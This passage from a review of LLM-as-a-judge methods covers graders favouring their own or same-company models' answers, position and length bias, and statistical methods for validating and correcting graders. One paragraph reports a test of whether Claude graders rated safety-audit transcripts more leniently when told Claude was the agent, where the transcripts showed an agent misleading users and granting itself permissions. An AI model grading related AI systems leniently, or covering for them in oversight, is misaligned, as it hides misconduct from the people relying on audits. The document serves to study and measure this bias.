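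Raw scores would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other graders did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a grader is strict with every model but less strict with itself.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) corrects for how strict each grader is when measuring self-preference. Nine models carried out 178 real requests from users of a scientific research tool, and three graders scored the results out of 10. Two of the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own work an average of 7.90, about 0.2 points less than the other two graders gave it, but it scored the other eight models about 1.0 point lower than those graders did. Its self-preference is the difference, 0.83 points. The same calculation gives 0.11 points for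 Grok 4.5.

This was enough to change the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 0.42 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 in the combined scores, but both other graders ranked Claude Opus 5 first. As in the medical study, some of the 0.83 may reflect disagreement about quality rather than self-preference, since no human expert scored the work.

Żatuchin's study addressed a narrower question and found no detectable self-preference. It re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each of the five had also written descriptions, so the data show whether a model chose its own texts more often than expected, given how popular those texts were with all five models and how often it chose model-written text in general.

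The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, so a large effect in this setting is unlikely. The preference for model-written text in general was far stronger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the self-preference result doesn't contradict the strong self-preference that newer models showed in the medical study.

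### Favouring models from the same company

Graders also favour answers from other models made by the same company. In the medical study, graders ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 positions higher than graders from other companies did. If they had favoured only their own answers, this average would have been much smaller, because half of it comes from the other model. Together with the 1.22 figure, it implies that graders moved the other model's answers up by roughly 1.2 positions and their own by roughly 1.4.

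K-Bench also found signs that graders favour models from their own family. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while the other two graders ranked it fourth. Luna gained 1.10 points, by a calculation similar to the one for Sol's own work. Both studies warn that they can't fully separate a family effect from other explanations, such as shared standards for what makes a good answer.

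### Whether the author's name matters

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a test of whether a grader is more lenient when told that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts in its safety audits, so such leniency could hide bad behaviour. The graders scored how safely an AI agent had acted in a set of transcripts, some of which showed it misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt named either Claude or another leading model as the agent. In fact, a weaker model that wasn't among the graders had produced all the transcripts, so the graders couldn't be responding to their own style.

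Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably better scores when told that the agent was Claude, especially when the prompt also reminded them that they were Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between and noticeably favoured itself in three of four versions of the test. The card dates from February 2026, so these figures don't cover later Claude models.

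A grader can pass this test and still favour its own writing. In the medical study, graders favoured their own answers even with all names hidden. Showing the names on 200 of the questions reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding names is sensible, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

### Order and length

Position bias can make self-preference appear or disappear. In the data that Żatuchin re-analysed, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 19.5 percentage points less often than the other models did, and Mixtral 8x22B chose its own 12.1 points more often. These apparent biases shrank to 1.9 and 0.2 points once Żatuchin removed the pairs in which the model's choice depended on the order of the descriptions.

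Each model saw every pair in both orders, so verdicts that depended on the order averaged out to 50%. Llama gave so many of these verdicts that its rate of choosing its own descriptions fell from 83% to 63%.

Graders may also favour longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model had written it. Some of this may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete, and completeness was one of the five grading criteria. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), whom Ansari and colleagues cite, found stronger evidence of bias in an experiment that paired long clinical answers with unrelated questions. Some graders still gave these answers high scores.

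### Which remedies worked

Grading each pair in both orders and counting changed verdicts as ties, as the MT-Bench study did, addresses position bias but not self-preference. In the medical study, adjusting for the order of the answers left the self-preference effect of 1.22 positions unchanged.

Rewriting both answers into the same style had a larger effect. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The result fits the familiarity explanation, but the method doesn't suit every task. If the rubric covers tone or clarity, rewriting removes part of what the grader should assess. The model doing the rewriting may also add or correct errors.

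The evidence on asking graders to reason before giving a verdict is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found the effect inconsistent once they applied their control. Five of their graders worked both ways. Averaging the published results gives the following excess preference for their own wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Test | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
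|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 2.1 | 8.5 |

With Roytburg and colleagues' control, self-preference on MMLU fell for all five graders. They write that it rose, but this is true only of the figures without the control. Their disagreement with Chen, Wei and colleagues is therefore mostly about maths, where some of the verdict-only averages are based on fewer than 30 questions. The two columns also cover different numbers of comparisons, so the table is only a rough guide.

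Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning before judging sometimes raised self-preference slightly. They had more success when the grader chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the result. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased graders, though much of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Just giving the grader a list of criteria may not help. In the medical study, self-preference was 1.22 positions with a five-part rubric and 1.26 without one.

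The most direct remedy is to use a grader from a different company than any of the evaluated models. Switching to another model from the same company probably won't be enough, given how strongly graders favoured their own company's other models. An outside grader can still favour model-written text in general, which matters when people wrote some of the answers. It may also be hard to find one when the comparison includes every major company's models. Brueckner and colleagues recommend either excluding the competing models from grading or adding enough neutral graders to outnumber the competing ones.

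## Methods for validating a grader and correcting its scores

Even a grader from an outside company can be more lenient towards one evaluated model than another, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose 35% of model A's answers are truly good, against 30% of model B's. The grader passes 90% of the good answers from either model, but it also wrongly passes 20% of A's bad answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. The pass rates it reports are:

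A: 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.445

B: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.480

B appears to lead by 3.5 points, although A is better by 5. This happens even though the grader is right about 80% of the time overall, given equal numbers of answers from the two models.

Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the damage:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − false-pass rate) / (share of good answers passed − false-pass rate)

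For A this gives (0.445 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.35. But the false-pass rate has to be the model's own. Averaged over both models' bad answers it is about 25%, and using that figure for both leaves the ranking the wrong way round:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 35% | 30% |
| Grader's report | 44.5% | 48% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 35% | 30% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 30% | 35% |

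*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds these two rates into its estimates. According to the paper, ignoring them can make results biased or unstable, especially when the grader's accuracy varies across the evaluation set.

Measuring the false-pass rates takes many expert labels. If experts label 100 answers from each model, the rates rest on about 65 bad answers from A and 70 from B. The 10-point difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Experts would need to label roughly 220 answers per model before the difference reached twice its standard error.

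Errors also cluster within a task. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The model was wrong on only 4.7% of points, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of the errors. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found that one grader met their thresholds across all 485 pairs of answers, but under a strict prompt it chose the answer marked as better in only 58 of the 154 pairs that tested precise instruction-following.

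### Testing whether a grader can stand in for a person

Measuring these error rates requires knowing which answers are good. When experts disagree, an evaluator can check whether the grader agrees with them about as closely as another expert would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three human annotators and, in many cases, 50 to 100 items.

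The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the grader. Suppose three experts have labelled the same 100 answers, and the test leaves out the first expert. On 12 answers the grader matches the other two experts better than the first expert does, on 16 the first expert matches them better, and on 72 the grader and the first expert tie. Ties count for both, so the grader is at least as good on 84% of answers and the first expert on 88%.

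Calderon and colleagues let the grader fall somewhat short of the human because it is so much cheaper. The margin is 20 percentage points when the grader would replace an expert, 15 for a skilled annotator and 10 for a crowd worker. Here the grader falls short by 4 points, which is 16 points inside the margin, or about three standard errors, so it wins this comparison. The test then repeats the comparison for the other two experts, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repetition. A grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people. It may still be worse than an expert, but by no more than the margin the evaluator has accepted.

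Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On a set of news summaries, no model passed until the prompt included four summaries with human scores. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The test used only 120 MT-Bench items with about two human verdicts each, so leaving out one person usually left a single verdict to compare against. Failing on so little data doesn't show that a model is a worse grader than a person.

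The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the grader's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) to rise by up to a tenth, so if three people reach an alpha of 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 when the grader replaces one of them. The method repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the data, and the grader passes if it stays within the margin in about 95% of them.

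Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, though trying up to five prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

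### Items with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreement between a grader and human raters comes from forcing a choice between two answers. Suppose ten people must label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Three think it clearly is toxic, three think it clearly isn't, and four think either answer is reasonable. If those four all choose "not toxic", the comment gets a 30% toxicity rating, although 70% consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. A grader whose judgment of the comment matches theirs exactly could still answer "toxic", and a standard agreement check would count that as an error.

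*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting people select every rating they find reasonable. The evaluator works out how often people select each rating, then does the same for the grader by querying it repeatedly. The best grader is the one whose ratings lead to the same decisions as people's ratings, such as which comments to filter out, or to the same estimates, such as how common toxic comments are.

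In the toxicity experiment with five commercial models, the usual method chose a grader that performed 34% worse than the one the new method chose. The final version of the paper extends the comparison to 11 tasks and nine models, and reports a performance loss of up to 31%. Both figures are worst cases, and the two methods give the same information when each item has one clear answer.

Item response theory, a statistical framework from educational testing, distinguishes strict graders from insensitive ones, which give similar scores to good and bad answers. It models each answer as having a hidden quality, and each grader as having a sensitivity to that quality and a set of cut-off points between scores, which are higher for strict graders. Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted separate cut-offs and sensitivities for different wordings of the grading prompt, which shows whether a grader's scores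 depend on the wording.

This method uses no expert labels, so the hidden quality may not be the one the rubric describes. Zhu also objects that Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't grade, because reliability also drops when the answers are similar in quality. Zhu's experiment shows the same problem with a different statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key, so anyone who treated it as the grader's reliability would have given a perfect grader the same poor mark.

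### Correcting scores with a small expert sample

Validation decides whether to use a grader. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the scores of a grader already in use. Experts label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between expert and grader on that sample to the grader's average on the full set:

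corrected score = grader's average on all answers + average of (expert − grader) on the sample

Suppose a grader passes 62% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 300 of them and pass 51%, while the grader passes 60% of the same 300. The corrected score is 0.62 + (0.51 − 0.60) = 0.53.

The experts' own 51% is also an unbiased estimate, but it doesn't use the grader's scores on the other 9,700 answers. The grader's pass rate was 2 points lower on the sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly worse than average, and the correction adds those 2 points back. The correction also makes the estimate more precise if the grader agrees with the experts often enough. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 5.7 points to 4.4. Experts working alone would need about 500 labels to match that. If the grader and the experts disagree on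 more than about a quarter of the sample, the corrected score is less precise than the experts' average, unless the evaluator gives the grader's scores less weight.

The correction works only if the sample is random. Experts who review only the answers the grader passed will never find the good ones it failed. Each evaluated model also needs its own sample because a grader's errors differ from model to model, so comparing ten models this way takes 3,000 labels. The method also treats the expert labels as the truth, so if experts were forced to choose on ambiguous items, a problem Guerdan and colleagues point out, the corrected score will carry over the distortion.

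### The limit on saving expert labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no correction of this kind can cut the number of expert labels needed for a given precision by more than half, compared with averaging expert labels alone.

The pass-or-fail case shows where the limit comes from. Assume that the grader does better than chance, that its scores are free and unlimited, and that experts label a random sample. With the best weighting, the share of expert labels saved equals the squared correlation between the grader's scores and the experts'. Suppose the evaluated model is right on 90% of questions, and the grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The grader is most informative if its only mistakes are failing right answers. Even then, the squared correlation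 is only 0.44, so a job that needed 1,000 expert labels still needs 556. As both accuracies rise together toward 100%, the best possible saving approaches one half.

This limit doesn't apply to the grader in the earlier example, which agreed with experts 85% of the time while the evaluated model was right only about half the time. A detailed rubric or a reference answer may also make a grader more accurate than the model it evaluates. The limit matters most when a developer tests a new model that may be better than any available grader, which is also when experts are slowest and most expensive. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found that the actual savings were even smaller than the limit allows.

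Choosing carefully which answers experts label can reduce the labeling needed to estimate how well a grader agrees with them. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) draws 20 random subsets of answers and measures the grader's agreement with several other models on each. Experts then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. Compared with labeling a random subset, this reduced the error of the estimate by an average of 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5%. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, and the method works only if subsets that are typical for the other models are also typical for people.

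### Panels of graders

If five graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But graders tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the majority is right only about 71% of the time.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be hard for graders. Across repeated queries to the same model, errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. Taking five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

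In the same study, letting two graders debate raised accuracy by up to 32 points, but some of the gain may have come from repairing badly formatted replies. The software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened.

Weighting the panel's members can help more than adding votes. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) used item response theory to give more weight to graders whose scores respond strongly to the hidden quality of an answer. With five graders scoring 1,600 news summaries, the correlation with expert scores rose from 0.521 for a plain average to 0.556. Because the weights come entirely from the graders' own scores, the method could reduce the influence of the one grader that catches a kind of error most of the panel misses.

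### Replacing the grader with a newer version

Changing the grader can change a model's score even when the model's answers stay the same. Zheng and colleagues expected this to affect pointwise scores more than pairwise verdicts. A newer version of a grader isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang compared four successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7, and found no significant improvement from one to the next on any of four datasets. In the pairwise tests, neighbouring releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and the newest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but further increases in size brought less consistent gains.

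Equal accuracy doesn't make two graders interchangeable. Two graders that are each right on 86% of pairs can disagree on as many as 28% if they make their mistakes on different pairs. When a score jumps after a grader update, the jump may therefore come entirely from the grader. The same applies to smaller changes, and Usami and colleagues treat any change to the grader's model, prompt template, rubric, sampling settings, answer-reading code or serving software as creating a new grader.

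Checking a new grader takes less work than checking the first one, because the expert labels describe the answers and can be reused. An evaluator can run the new grader on the labelled answers and calculate its error rates for each evaluated model. Rescoring the old answers with the new grader also keeps past and present results comparable. Adding a new evaluated model requires new expert labels, since that model may make different kinds of mistakes.

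### Validation in practice

Anthropic made validation a condition of its $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, which took applications until 21 September, apparently in 2026. Its guidance asks applicants to calibrate graders against expert labels, report how well the two agree, consider a grader other than the models under test, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. Anthropic lists "Circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model, as a common fault.

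The guidance sets no minimum level of agreement, and its suggested sample sizes may be too small to measure a grader's errors. For complex conversations, it suggests at least 100 items. If experts fail 20 of the 100 items and the grader wrongly passes 4 of those 20, its false-pass rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the political even-handedness of responses from Claude and competing models. As a check, its appendix reports results from a GPT-5 grader on 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one merely called the issue complex, or when one side got deeper and better-supported arguments. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

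Part of the gap may be technical, because Anthropic couldn't set the same confidence threshold for both graders. Claude's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, while GPT-5's came from its written output. But the disagreement also exposed an ambiguity in the rubric, and it affected one evaluated model more than the others, which can distort rankings. A second grader can reveal such a problem, but a person has to decide which reading of the rubric is right.

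*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, of which 13 used no human expert to validate the grader. The other 36 used a median of three experts. Only three studies tested for position bias, and only two tested for self-preference.

GPT models were the only graders in 27 of the 49 studies. Li and colleagues consider this risky when a GPT model also wrote the medical text. None of the studies checked whether the grader's scores stayed stable over time, so a model update could have changed their results without anyone noticing.
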